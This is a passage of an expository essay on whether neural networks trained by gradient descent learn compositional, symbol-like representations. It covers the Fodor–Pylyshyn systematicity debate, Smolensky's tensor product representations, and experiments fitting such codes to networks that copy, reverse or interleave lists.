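# Can gradient descent learn a language of thought in vectors without being forced to by its training data?

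## The language of thought and the ways training can press for it

The language of thought hypothesis holds that thinking takes place in an internal language, in which simple symbols combine by rules into complex ones. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the idea its modern form in his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*. The language he had in mind is not English or any other spoken language, and nobody can observe it by looking inward. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares it to the machine language of a computer. Fodor thought that people are born with it, because he believed they must already have a mental language to learn their first spoken one.

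Artificial neural networks offer a way to test whether such a language could instead be learned. A network's settings start as random numbers, and gradient descent improves them through many small adjustments. The network stores information as lists of numbers and needs no built-in system of symbols, so if one appears after training, learning can produce it. A harder question is whether the training data allowed any other outcome.

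### What makes a representation language-like

The usual definition of a language of thought comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. It requires combinatorial syntax and compositional semantics. Combinatorial syntax means that some representations are atoms and others are compounds, whose parts are themselves atoms or compounds. Compositional semantics means that the content of a compound depends on the contents of its parts and how they are arranged.

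The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* uses formal logic to illustrate how the meaning of a compound depends on both its symbols and their arrangement. Let A stand for "Gail is tall" and B for "Alan is bald". The compound A → B ("if A, then B") is false only when A is true and B is false. So if Gail is tall and Alan is not bald, A → B is false and B → A is true, although both contain the same symbols. Likewise, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words but mean different things. Researchers call the elements of such a structure its fillers (here the words) and the positions they occupy its roles (subject, verb, object). In a language of thought, fillers are independent of roles, so "cats" is the same symbol whether it is the subject or the object.

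Fodor and Pylyshyn added a condition on processing. A rule that goes from "P and Q" to P has to work because of the form of the expression, whatever P and Q are. A system that contained structured expressions but ignored their structure when processing them would not qualify. So anyone studying a network has to show both that its vectors are structured and that the network uses that structure in its computation.

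One argument that minds have a language of thought appeals to productivity, the capacity to form endlessly many thoughts from a limited stock of parts. A speaker can go from "it's raining" to "she knows that it's raining" to "he believes that she knows that it's raining", and there is no longest sentence. A finite mind cannot store endlessly many thoughts separately, so it must build them from parts. One objection is that nobody's thoughts actually go on forever. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, leading advocates of neural networks in the 1980s, pointed to "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is short but nearly unreadable. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered with a line from the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, in which a dog chases a cat that has eaten a rat that lived in the house. This line also nests clause within clause, but it is easy to understand. They attributed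 the difficulty of the other sentence to limited memory.

Fodor and Pylyshyn preferred to base their case on systematicity, which doesn't depend on any claim about infinity. Native speakers who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorized a phrase book might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never like that, and Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thinkers aren't either. If the thought that John loves the girl and the thought that the girl loves John consist of the same reusable parts, anyone who can think one can also think the other.

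*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts an objection to this argument by the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, who points out that compositional representations do not by themselves make a system systematic. A symbol system could still have a grammar that can represent John loving someone but not someone loving John. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) accept that such systems are possible, but reply that excluding those sentences requires an extra rule, so symbol systems are systematic by default. Their reply relies on simplicity, and whether gradient descent favors the same kind of simplicity is an open question.

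### What a neural network contains

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights of their connections, adds up the results, and passes the total through a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero, to produce its activation. A layer is a group of units working side by side, and the list of their activations is called an activation vector. A layer turns an incoming vector h into f(Wh + b), where the matrix W holds the weights, b is a list of constants, and f is the nonlinear function. A layer of 1,000 units encodes each input as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The design does not reserve some of those dimensions for the subject of a sentence and others for the object.

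Training sets a network's weights. A loss function L measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves every weight a small step downhill: w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. This repeats, often many thousands of times. Smolensky (1988) noted in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that the units in the middle of a network represent neither the input nor the output. The training examples therefore never specify what values these units should take. The loss depends on them only through the output, so two networks with identical outputs get identical losses even if their internal codes are entirely different.

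Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate vector for each. "Cats chase dogs." has four vectors at every layer, including one for the period. The vector at each position is called the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something, and adds the result back. The residual stream at one position has no information from the others unless a layer moves it there.

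Attention moves information between positions. At each position the network multiplies the vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys at other positions, converts these scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are matrices of the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query or key. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) gives a grammatical example in which the query at a verb might search for a direct object, the key at "John" might mark it as a candidate, and the value would then carry "John" to the verb. Any such searches are learned in training rather than programmed. Older recurrent networks, in their basic form, lack attention. They read one token at a time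 and compress everything they have read into a single vector.

### The dilemma of 1988

Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing against connectionism, the movement that proposed neural networks as models of the mind. They asked readers to imagine a network in which activating a node labelled "A&B" activates a node labelled "A". This resembles the logical inference from A&B to A, but the labels are only in the diagram. The A&B node has no part that means A, and relabelling it wouldn't change how the network runs. On the tape of a symbolic computer, by contrast, the expression "A&B" contains an "A", and the machine draws the inference by detaching it. Spreading a node's activity over many units doesn't solve the problem, because those units need not be meaningful parts.

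They also objected to the simpler fix of giving a network one feature for John-as-lover and another for John-as-beloved. If both features are atoms, they are no more related to each other than either is to "has a handle".

The abstract of *Systematicity redux* states the resulting dilemma. Networks either cannot explain why thought is systematic, and so fail as a theory of how the mind works, or explain it by implementing a language of thought, and so offer no alternative to one. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) recalls that, in the second case, Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a network's internal states "irrelevant for psychological theory", much as a computer's wiring is irrelevant to someone reading its program.

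The philosopher David Chalmers found a flaw in the argument that networks cannot be systematic. The argument relies on features that all networks share, including networks that implement symbol systems, which everyone agrees are possible. As Russin and colleagues explain, it would therefore rule out systematicity in those networks too. A weaker claim survives this objection and is hard to dispute. Fodor and a later co-author, Brian McLaughlin, wrote that the basic theory of networks is "absolutely indifferent" between systematic and unsystematic wiring. If so, whether a network is systematic must depend on its particular architecture and training.

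McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, sort the responses into three positions. Eliminativists think that the success of networks allows cognitive science to drop symbols. They regard symbolic theories as rough summaries, "occasionally useful but often misleading", as McClelland and colleagues put it in 2010. Implementationalists, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, think that a network can behave like a symbol system only if it implements one internally. Smolensky's intermediate position, limitivism, is that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but in practice realize them only approximately. In his account, a network satisfies many soft numerical constraints at once, and the result can look as if it came from hard rules even though the network applies none. He compared the relation between networks and symbol systems to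 that between quantum and classical mechanics. He also proposed the tensor product representation, a specific mathematical way for vectors to represent fillers in roles.

These positions predict different things about a trained network. If the eliminativists are right, a symbolic description of its vectors should fit loosely and fail when researchers use it to edit the network. If the implementationalists are right, the description should fit exactly. If Smolensky is right, it should fit closely, and the departures from it may themselves be useful. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, also expect an intermediate answer, but they locate symbols more in the problems that minds have to solve than in the machinery that solves them.

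### What a network represents and what it does

A network has compositional representations if it encodes an input by systematically combining encodings of the input's parts. It shows compositional generalization if it gives correct answers on new combinations of familiar parts. These two properties are often confused in this debate, but neither guarantees the other.

In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) draw a warning from animal psychology. In one task, an animal sees two matching shapes and has to pick another matching pair over a mismatched one. Success may not mean that the animal grasps the relation "same", because Michael Young and colleagues showed that certain animals were responding to how much variety a set of items contained, which requires no idea of sameness. A network can also learn a shortcut, a rule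 that gives right answers on much or all of the training data without representing the structure that produced them.

The reverse inference also fails, because a system can have compositional representations and still fail on cases missing from its training data. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about word2vec, an early system that assigns each word a vector. In a famous result, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". Even if this pattern is real (later work has questioned it), word2vec is only a lookup table. If "queen" never appeared in the training text, nothing would have moved its vector into place, so the system would fail on that word even though the words it had learned had compositional representations. It is unknown whether something similar explains why transformers have trouble with new combinations. Vegner and colleagues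 mention another possibility, that one part of a network has systematic representations but a later part uses them poorly.

So researchers have to look inside the network, and linear decoding is the simpler tool for this. A researcher collects the vectors for many sentences, fits a linear map to predict something about each sentence, such as its subject noun, and tests the map on new sentences. If it works, the vectors carry that information in an easily readable form, though the network may never use it. Success on the sentences used to fit the map is very weak evidence, because when the vectors have more dimensions than there are sentences, a linear map can usually reproduce any labels, even random ones.

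Causal intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher runs the network partway, edits its vectors according to a hypothesis, and then runs the remaining layers. McCoy and colleagues give a network "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and move "clever" from the subject's adjective role to the object's. If the hypothesis is right, the network should then behave as if the lawyer were the clever one. A predicted change in output is much better evidence than a successful decoder. A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the hypothesis may be wrong or the edit may have missed a copy of the same information in another vector.

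An edit that replaces "cats-as-subject" with "dogs-as-subject" would work just as well in a network that had a separate atom for every word in every position, the scheme that Fodor and Pylyshyn complained about. To rule out that scheme, McCoy and colleagues also check whether their description of a network predicts its vectors for pairs of words and positions that they left out when fitting the description. Neither tool shows why the structure arose.

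### How hard the data push

If someone finds that a trained network represents roles and fillers and uses them, how surprising this is depends on what else training could have produced. Training pressure is whatever makes a compositional representation lower the loss more than the alternatives do. One can think of it as the gap in loss between the best compositional solution and the best structureless solution that the network could learn. The structure may be built in, required, favored or unforced.

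Some researchers build a language of thought into the architecture. Their networks keep separate vectors for roles and fillers and multiply them together, so any setting of the weights yields a structured code. Structure found in these networks therefore reflects the designer's intentions. Ordinary transformers have no such built-in roles, but their architecture isn't neutral either. Griffiths and colleagues liken attention to the memory lookup of a symbolic computer, because information at one position can direct the network to another.

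A task requires the structure if no network could do the task without it. McCoy and colleagues trained small networks to reverse lists of up to six letters, using 50,000 of the more than 320 million possible lists. To reverse an unfamiliar list, a network must encode which letters the list contains and the position of each one. Sorting the letters alphabetically doesn't require their positions, because the original order doesn't affect the answer. The reversal task determines what the network must encode but not how, so training still has to find an encoding. A large enough network can memorize any finite set of examples, so "required" has to mean required for success on lists outside the training set, or on more examples than the network can store.

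In the favored case, shortcuts exist but often fail on the training data. For example, a network might have to name the chaser in each sentence. The shortcut "pick the first noun" works for "cats chase dogs" but fails for "dogs are chased by cats". If one training sentence in a hundred is passive, the shortcut is right 99% of the time, and little loss remains to push the network toward a better method. If half are passive, the shortcut is right only half the time. Data diversity, meaning how many different elements, combinations and rules the examples contain, matters more here than the number of examples, because the shortcut fails no more often on a million active sentences than on a thousand.

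Ordinary text probably belongs in this group. Griffiths and colleagues stress that language models typically learn from data that symbolic systems generated, such as sentences that follow a grammar and programs that follow a syntax. A model that ignored those systems would repeatedly make worse predictions. McCoy and colleagues take their results as evidence that symbolic structure can emerge through learning, but they allow that this may depend on data of this kind.

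Training data doesn't force a model to learn a language of thought when a solution without structure fits the data just as well. The philosopher Gareth Evans described a toy language with ten names and ten predicates, which together make 100 sentences. A speaker who knows twenty meanings and a rule for combining them would agree on all 100 sentences with a speaker who knows a separate fact for each one. Goodale and Mascarenhas shrink the example to a language of four sentences (aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb), for which a plain list is probably the most efficient solution.

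Only this case cleanly tests whether gradient descent finds structure without being forced to. If a network trained on all of Evans's sentences learned twenty reusable parts, the need for right answers could not explain it, because the list of 100 facts gives right answers too. The cause would have to be gradient descent itself, the starting weights or the architecture's biases. If the network learned the list instead, that would show only that structure needs pressure from training, and it might still be easy to learn under that pressure. Finding structure in a network trained on a task that requires it proves that gradient descent can learn structure, but doesn't show whether it would have done so without the requirement. We therefore need to place each experiment on this scale before counting its result for or against unforced structure.

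Classifying an experiment as unforced takes some care, because training may still favor one of two equally accurate solutions. Many training recipes, for example, penalize large weights. If twenty parts and a rule need smaller weights than 100 separate facts, the penalty favors the structured solution even though the data do not.

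## How a vector can hold a structured thought

A vector can encode a structured thought if someone designs the encoding by hand. Smolensky developed the best-known method, the tensor product representation, partly in response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It solves a problem that simpler schemes do not.

Suppose a network represents "cats" by the vector (1, 0) and "dogs" by (0, 1). The simplest way to represent both at once is to add the vectors, which gives (1, 1). But addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same sum. The sum shows which animals the sentence mentions, but not which one chases the other. McCoy and colleagues point out that 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 would also become identical, as would Lewis Carroll's "I breathe when I sleep" and "I sleep when I breathe". Longer vectors wouldn't help, because a sum never depends on the order of its terms. To tell such sentences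 apart, a network has to record which element goes with which position, which cognitive scientists call the binding problem.

One remedy is to reserve part of the vector for each position. If the first two numbers hold the subject and the next two hold the object, "cats chase dogs" is (1, 0, 0, 1) and "dogs chase cats" is (0, 1, 1, 0). Many early networks worked this way. Smolensky objected in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* that reserved slots rigidly limit the number of positions. They also prevent similar positions from having similar codes. His own method includes reserved slots as a special case, but also lets every position use every number in the vector.

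### Multiplying words by positions

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gave each role a vector of its own, just as each filler has one. To bind a filler f to a role r, one takes their tensor product, f ⊗ r, which contains every product of a number from f and a number from r. If f has m numbers and r has n, the result is a grid with m rows and n columns. The code for a whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

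Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

For example, we can keep the same vectors for "cats" and "dogs", use (1, 1) for the subject role and (1, −1) for the object role, and ignore the verb for now.

| | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject binding | cats ⊗ subject = rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) | dogs ⊗ subject = rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) |
| Object binding | dogs ⊗ object = rows (0, 0) and (1, −1) | cats ⊗ object = rows (1, −1) and (0, 0) |
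| Sum | rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) | rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) |

The two sentences now have different codes. The order of addition still makes no difference, but the multiplication has already marked each word with its position.

"Cats" enters both calculations as the same vector, (1, 0), unlike in a scheme Fodor and Pylyshyn had rejected, where cats-as-subject and cats-as-object are unrelated atoms. Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues give the example of "lock" in *Neurocompositional computing*. It contributes the same meaning to "unlock" and "lockable", although it is the second part of one and the first part of the other. A tensor product representation uses the same vector for "lock" in both words, so whatever a network learns about that vector can apply to both.

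Ordinary units add up weighted inputs but don't multiply one input by another, so Smolensky's diagrams include special junctions that multiply. A standard network with suitable weights doesn't need these junctions if its roles are fixed. For a fixed role r, f ⊗ r is f with each number copied and rescaled, and ordinary connection weights can do that. To bind a word to the subject role (1, 1), the network sends each of the word's numbers to two units with weights 1 and 1. For the object role, the weights are 1 and −1.

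### Getting the words back

A code is only useful if later parts of the network can read it. To find the subject of "cats chase dogs", multiply each row of the grid by (1/2, 1/2), entry by entry, and add the products. The top row gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and the bottom row gives 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, so the subject is (1, 0), or "cats". Multiplying by (1/2, −1/2) instead gives the object, (0, 1), or "dogs". Smolensky calls this operation unbinding.

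It works because the dot product of (1/2, 1/2) with the subject role is 1 and with the object role is 0. In general, suppose uᵢ is a vector whose dot product with rᵢ is 1 and with every other role is 0. Multiplying the whole code by uᵢ gives Σⱼ fⱼ(rⱼ·uᵢ), which equals fᵢ because every other term is 0. Smolensky proved that such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If each role also has only one filler, unbinding is exact. The drawback is that more roles require longer vectors, since ten independent roles need vectors of at least ten numbers.

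If the roles are not independent, unbinding a word also brings in parts of others, as adding the verb to the example shows. Let "cats" be (1, 0, 0), "dogs" (0, 1, 0) and "chase" (0, 0, 1), and let the verb role be (1, 0), which is half the subject role plus half the object role. "Cats chase dogs" now has the rows (1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 0). Unbinding the subject with (1/2, 1/2) gives (1, 0, 1/2), which is "cats" with half of "chase" mixed in. Smolensky calls this "intrusion". "Cats" is still the nearest word, so the network could recover from the error, but each further role would add more intrusion.

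Errors build up gradually as a structure holds more bindings. Smolensky analyzed role vectors of length 1 that point in random directions, and used each role's own vector to unbind it, which is exact when the roles are at right angles to each other. If each role vector has N numbers, the average intrusion from one role into another is about √(2/(π(N − 1))). With 1,000 numbers, that is about 2.5%, so a structure can hold about 40 bindings before the expected intrusions add up to the size of the right answer. Smolensky considered this estimate very conservative, because it adds up the sizes of errors that partly cancel.

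Unbinding can also recover a word's role from the word. Multiplying the original two-row grid by "cats" gives its top row, (1, 1), which is the subject role. For "cats chase cats", the same operation gives (2, 0), the sum of the two roles that "cats" fills.

A network can act on the structure without extracting any words. Flipping the signs in the second column of the grid turns the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (1, −1) and (1, 1), which changes "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats". The same flip exchanges the subject and object of any sentence encoded with these roles, because it turns each role vector into the other and leaves the fillers unchanged. This meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for processes that depend on an expression's form, whatever its contents. Smolensky proved that a single linear operation can also remove the first item of a list or extract one branch of a tree.

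### Choosing the roles

Roles can be defined in more than one way. In a string of letters, the obvious roles are first, second, third and so on. A role can also be defined by the neighboring letters, so that the "b" in "aba" fills the role "between an a and an a". Rumelhart and McClelland used neighbor roles in a network that learned the past tense of English verbs. Smolensky thought these roles suited the task because the right ending depends on the sound at the end of the verb, not on how many sounds come before it. With neighbor roles, however, the strings "aaa" and "aaaa" contain the same set of bindings, so a list of which bindings occur cannot distinguish them.

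Anyone looking for such a code in a trained network therefore has to work out which roles the network uses. If a network uses neighbor roles, a test that assumes numbered positions may find little structure.

### Structure that looks like noise

McCoy and colleagues look for a more flexible version of the code:

W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here one first writes the grid as a single list of numbers. The matrix W stretches, rotates or otherwise mixes the list and can change its length, and the vector b shifts the result.

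Their simplest illustration uses pairs of letters, with A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3. CA is then (3, 1), which is easy to read. If W has the rows (2, 1) and (−1, 1), and b is (5, 0), then CA becomes (12, −2), BA becomes (10, −1) and AC becomes (10, 2). Changing the first letter from A to B still adds the same vector, (2, −1), whatever the second letter is, though someone who saw only these numbers would have trouble spotting any system in them.

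A later layer of the network can use the scrambled code as well as the tidy one, because every layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix and adding constants. Suppose a layer with weights V and constants c works correctly on the tidy code x. If W has an inverse, a layer with weights VW⁻¹ and constants c − VW⁻¹b gives the same results on the scrambled code Wx + b. The loss is the same for both codes, so we should expect a trained network's vectors to look scrambled even if they have a perfectly regular structure.

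The freedom to choose W also makes the formula easier to fit. If the filler vectors are linearly independent and the role vectors are too, then so are all their products, and some W can send each product to any vector. The formula would then fit even a network with an unrelated atom for every word in every position. A close fit alone is therefore weak evidence of reusable parts. The evidence is stronger if the filler vectors have far fewer dimensions than there are fillers, or if the formula also passes the test on left-out pairs.

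### Sentences inside sentences

In "Ann knows that cats chase dogs", "cats" is the subject of a clause that is the object of "knows". A tensor product representation can express this by binding twice, as cats ⊗ subject ⊗ object. The result is a three-dimensional block of numbers instead of a flat grid.

Each level of nesting multiplies the size of the code by the length of a role vector. With m numbers per filler and n per role, an element at depth d takes m × nᵈ numbers. If fillers have 100 numbers and roles have 10, one level takes 1,000 numbers, two take 10,000, and four take a million. Elements at different depths also have different shapes. The binding for "Ann" is a grid and the one for "cats" is a block, so a network cannot simply add them.

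Smolensky's treatment of trees avoids the mismatch by giving every position in the tree a role vector in one shared space. But the number of positions in a binary tree doubles with each level, and exact unbinding needs an independent vector for every position in use, so the growth is again exponential. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, reports that Smolensky suggested a hard limit on depth, such as four levels. A depth limit doesn't necessarily rule out the code as a model of thought, since Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves attributed people's trouble with deeply nested sentences to limited memory. But it makes the full tensor product impractical for large structures.

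### Squeezing the code into a fixed size

Plate's alternative keeps the vector the same length however complex the structure becomes. It replaces the tensor product with circular convolution, which compresses the grid by adding up its entries along diagonals that wrap around at the edges. For a filler f and a role r with n numbers each, the result t also has n numbers:

tⱼ = Σₖ fₖ rⱼ₋ₖ

The subscripts wrap around, so the one before 0 is n − 1. The result can be a filler in another binding without the vector getting longer, which solves the problem of nesting.

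The compression loses information. In the two-number example, "cats chase dogs" becomes (0, 2) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (2, 0), so the codes still differ. But Plate's unbinding operation, circular correlation, gives (2, 2) for the subject of either sentence, which is equally close to "cats" and "dogs". Two numbers are too few for unbinding to work, so Plate used random vectors, typically with hundreds or thousands of numbers. The unwanted products then mostly cancel and leave a noisy copy of the right filler. A separate clean-up memory stores the vectors of all known items and finds the closest match to this copy.

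This works because the network only has to pick the filler out of a set of known items. Plate calculated that identifying three pairs of items from a set of 1,024 takes slightly less than 60 bits of information. A vector of 512 numbers can store the three pairs easily, whereas a full tensor product of two such vectors would need 262,144 numbers.

Other researchers have proposed other ways to bind vectors. Gayler named the family vector symbolic architectures and traced all of them back to Smolensky's tensor products. The connection is also mathematical. Adding up a grid along its diagonals is a linear operation, so Plate's code is W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) with one particular W. Smolensky and Géraldine Legendre showed in 2006 that many rival schemes are also tensor product representations compressed by a linear map, as Smolensky and colleagues recount. So if the transformed formula fits a trained network,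 the network may be using any of several binding methods, and it may never compute a full tensor product.

*Tensors and compositionality in neural systems* (Martin and Doumas, 2019) argues that a brain that bound by multiplication could not achieve the compositionality of human thought. One problem is that the similarity of two bindings, measured by their dot product, is the similarity of their fillers times the similarity of their roles. In the worked example, cats-as-subject and dogs-as-subject therefore have a similarity of zero, although both are subjects. The problem is less severe if the filler vectors overlap, as they would if all animal words shared some features. Unbinding with a filler can also still recover the role. The information is therefore available to a network, but this doesn't settle whether human brains bind in this way.

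### Can parts cause anything if they aren't there?

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin replied to Smolensky that a tensor product vector doesn't contain its parts. Anyone who writes "Jack loves Jill" has also written "Jack", but the grid with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) doesn't contain the vector (1, 0) for "cats". Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, quotes their requirement that a classical constituent be "tokened" (actually present) whenever the whole expression is. In Aydede's reading, they were mainly concerned that if "cats" isn't there, it can't cause anything, so the network can't be responding to the structure of the thought.

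They also complained that a vector has no unique set of parts. The grid in the example is also the sum of (1, 1) ⊗ (1, 0) and (1, −1) ⊗ (0, 1), which has different fillers in different roles. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, answers that symbols have the same problem. Nothing in the letters "Jack loves Jill" forces a machine to split them into words rather than into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". The machine's construction determines which division it uses, and a network's wiring can do the same. Identifying a network's fillers and roles therefore requires looking at how codes vary across many inputs and at what later layers do with them, since one vector alone is not enough.

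In Smolensky's account, the activations of individual units cause the network's behavior, and no separate object called "cats" acts on them. Fillers and roles explain the same behavior at another level of description, because they describe patterns across many units and let us predict what will follow from those patterns. He thought a symbolic description of a network could be useful even if the network doesn't carry out symbolic operations one after another.

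A change of coordinates also makes Fodor and McLaughlin's demand for literal parts look arbitrary. Multiplying the example grid by the matrix with rows (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, −1/2) gives a grid with columns (1, 0) and (0, 1). "Cats" and "dogs" now sit side by side, as in the scheme with reserved slots. Smolensky noted that a network whose units only add up weighted inputs can behave identically with either code. It would be strange if "cats" could affect the output with one code but not the other. Smolensky added that the equivalence breaks down when units are nonlinear, and that even linear networks using the two codes may differ in what they can learn. So the choice of coordinates may affect what gradient descent learns even where it doesn't affect what a network can represent.

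Whether such a network has a language of thought depends partly on how we define the term. Guarini thinks it offers a real alternative to the classical theory, because its representations lack literal parts and so it must process them differently. Aydede replies that a system has a language of thought if its representations have combinatorial structure and its processes are sensitive to that structure. Putting the parts one after another is only one way to build such structure.

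*Connectionist Languages of Thought* likewise defends Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion against Smolensky's counterexample. Aydede has the stronger case, because the arguments from productivity and systematicity require reusable parts and rules for combining them, but don't require the parts to be visible. Researchers can now test the causal question with intervention experiments.

### Systematic by design or by training

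Another objection from Fodor and McLaughlin doesn't depend on whether representations have literal parts. They granted that Smolensky could wire a network so that it can represent aRb (say, that John loves the girl) if and only if it can represent bRa. But they said he could equally well wire one that can represent aRb if and only if it can represent something unrelated, such as *The Last of the Mohicans*. In their view, a network can therefore be systematic but, unlike a classical mind, doesn't have to be.

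Guarini replies that the objection treats all networks as one architecture. In a network built to use tensor products, systematicity follows from the architecture. Once the network has vectors for John, the girl, loving and the roles, multiplication and addition guarantee codes for both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Hadley similarly argues that some connectionist architectures make systematicity necessary, as Fodor and McLaughlin demanded. Smolensky makes the same charge against classical theorists, saying that they stipulate systematicity rather than explain it. Aizawa's point that a symbol system's grammar can allow one of these sentences without the other supports Smolensky's charge.

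These replies work for networks designed to use tensor products, but not for ordinary networks. An ordinary network could combine reusable filler and role vectors. If it is large enough, it could instead give every sentence an unrelated code, like Evans's speaker who knows 100 separate facts. Fodor and McLaughlin's objection to the theory therefore becomes a question about which of these codes gradient descent finds, and on what data.

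A result of Smolensky's shows how the training data could matter. In a tensor product representation, the code for "cats chase dogs" minus the code for "birds chase dogs" equals the code for "cats chase fish" minus the code for "birds chase fish", because each difference is the change from "birds" to "cats" as the subject. A linear output layer's responses to three of these sentences therefore determine its response to the fourth. If the correct responses follow the same pattern, a network that learns three of them gets the fourth right without training on it. If they don't, no linear layer can produce all four from this code, and training has to change the code or use nonlinear layers to handle the exceptions. With an unstructured code of four linearly independent vectors, a linear layer can fit either set of responses, but training on three sentences need not give the right answer to the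 fourth.

Smolensky described a network that uses gradient descent to find the role vectors that minimize errors in unbinding, but the designer still supplies the list of roles and the rule for combining them with fillers. In 1990 he doubted that theorists could leave a network to learn its own representations for language, because the learning rules and simulators of the time did not seem powerful enough. Even if they became so, he wrote, someone would still have to explain how the learned representations worked, and he expected that to require the kind of analysis he had developed for tensor products.

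## Small networks trained to copy, reverse or sort lists

Smolensky doubted whether networks could learn such codes with the tools of 1990. McCoy and colleagues have since looked for tensor product representations in ordinary trained networks, starting with small ones that rearrange lists of letters. The letters are random, so a network cannot predict one from the others and has to encode each letter and its position.

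### The networks and their tasks

Each list had one to six capital letters, and letters could repeat. Each network learned one of three tasks. Copying returns the list unchanged, and reversing turns Q M Z V R into R V Z M Q. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the two ends, which gives Q R M V Z. For each task, the researchers generated 50,000 examples for training, 2,000 for monitoring training and 5,000 for the final test.

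Each network has an encoder, which turns the list into one or more vectors of 64 numbers, and a decoder, which produces the output from those vectors. McCoy and colleagues compared four designs. A multi-layer perceptron takes in all six positions at once. A gated recurrent unit, or GRU, takes in one letter at a time and uses learned gates to control how much each new letter changes its vector. A standard transformer produces a separate vector for every letter, so it may never need to combine letters in one vector. The researchers therefore added a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder can read only the vector at the first position, so that vector has to hold the whole list.

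The experiment used 120 networks, ten for each combination of design and task, with different random starting weights. All scored almost perfectly on new lists.

### Replacing the encoder with a formula

The researchers call their method DISCOVER, short for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations". It starts from a guess about the roles. Suppose a network that reverses lists receives Q M Z C, and the guess is that the network counts positions from the left. Under that guess, the list consists of four pairs: Q in first place, M in second, Z in third and C in fourth.

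The next step is to fit the transformed tensor product formula, W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, to the network's encodings. With the network held fixed, gradient descent adjusts the letter vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output for each list is as close as possible to the vector the encoder produces.

Finally, the researchers remove the encoder and give the decoder the formula's vectors for the test lists. The decoder has never received vectors from the formula and gets no further training. An answer counts as correct only if the entire output list is right. This is a more meaningful measure than the distance between the formula's vectors and the encoder's, because a small error might ruin the output and a large one might not affect it.

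McCoy and colleagues tried five sets of roles. For Q M Z C, they are:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Roles in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | first | second | third | fourth | 6 |
| From the right | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last | 6 |
| From both ends | first of four | second of four | third of four | fourth of four | 21 |
| Neighbors | between the start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and the end | 729 |
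| No positions | present | present | present | present | 1 |

Counting from both ends gives 21 roles because a list of one letter has one possible position, a list of two has two, and so on up to six. Defining roles by neighbors gives 27 × 27 = 729, because each side of a letter can have any of 26 letters or the edge of the list. With no positions, the formula adds up the letters and loses their order.

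### How the networks recorded position

Roles counted from both ends reproduced the networks' behavior almost perfectly. Average accuracy was above 99% for eleven of the twelve combinations of design and task, and 97.3% for the other, bottleneck transformers that reversed lists. The formula without positions necessarily did badly on all three tasks.

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, had introduced the method using recurrent networks and lists of digits. Their results for GRUs show how the best roles depend on the task. The numbers are the share of lists that the decoder got right when it used the formula:

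| Task | From the left | From the right | From both ends | Neighbors | No positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Reverse | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Interleave | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Sort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

A network that copies a list has to produce the first digit first, so positions counted from the left matter most, while reversing starts with the last digit and relies mostly on positions counted from the right. Interleaving uses positions counted from both ends. The later networks mostly followed the same pattern.

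Counting from both ends was bound to do at least as well as counting from one, because the two-sided formula can fit any code that a one-sided formula can. The failures of the one-sided schemes are more informative, since they show that the formula cannot fit every code. If roles count from the left, for example, changing the first letter from Q to V has to add the same vector to the code whether the list has two letters or six, and many possible codes would break that rule.

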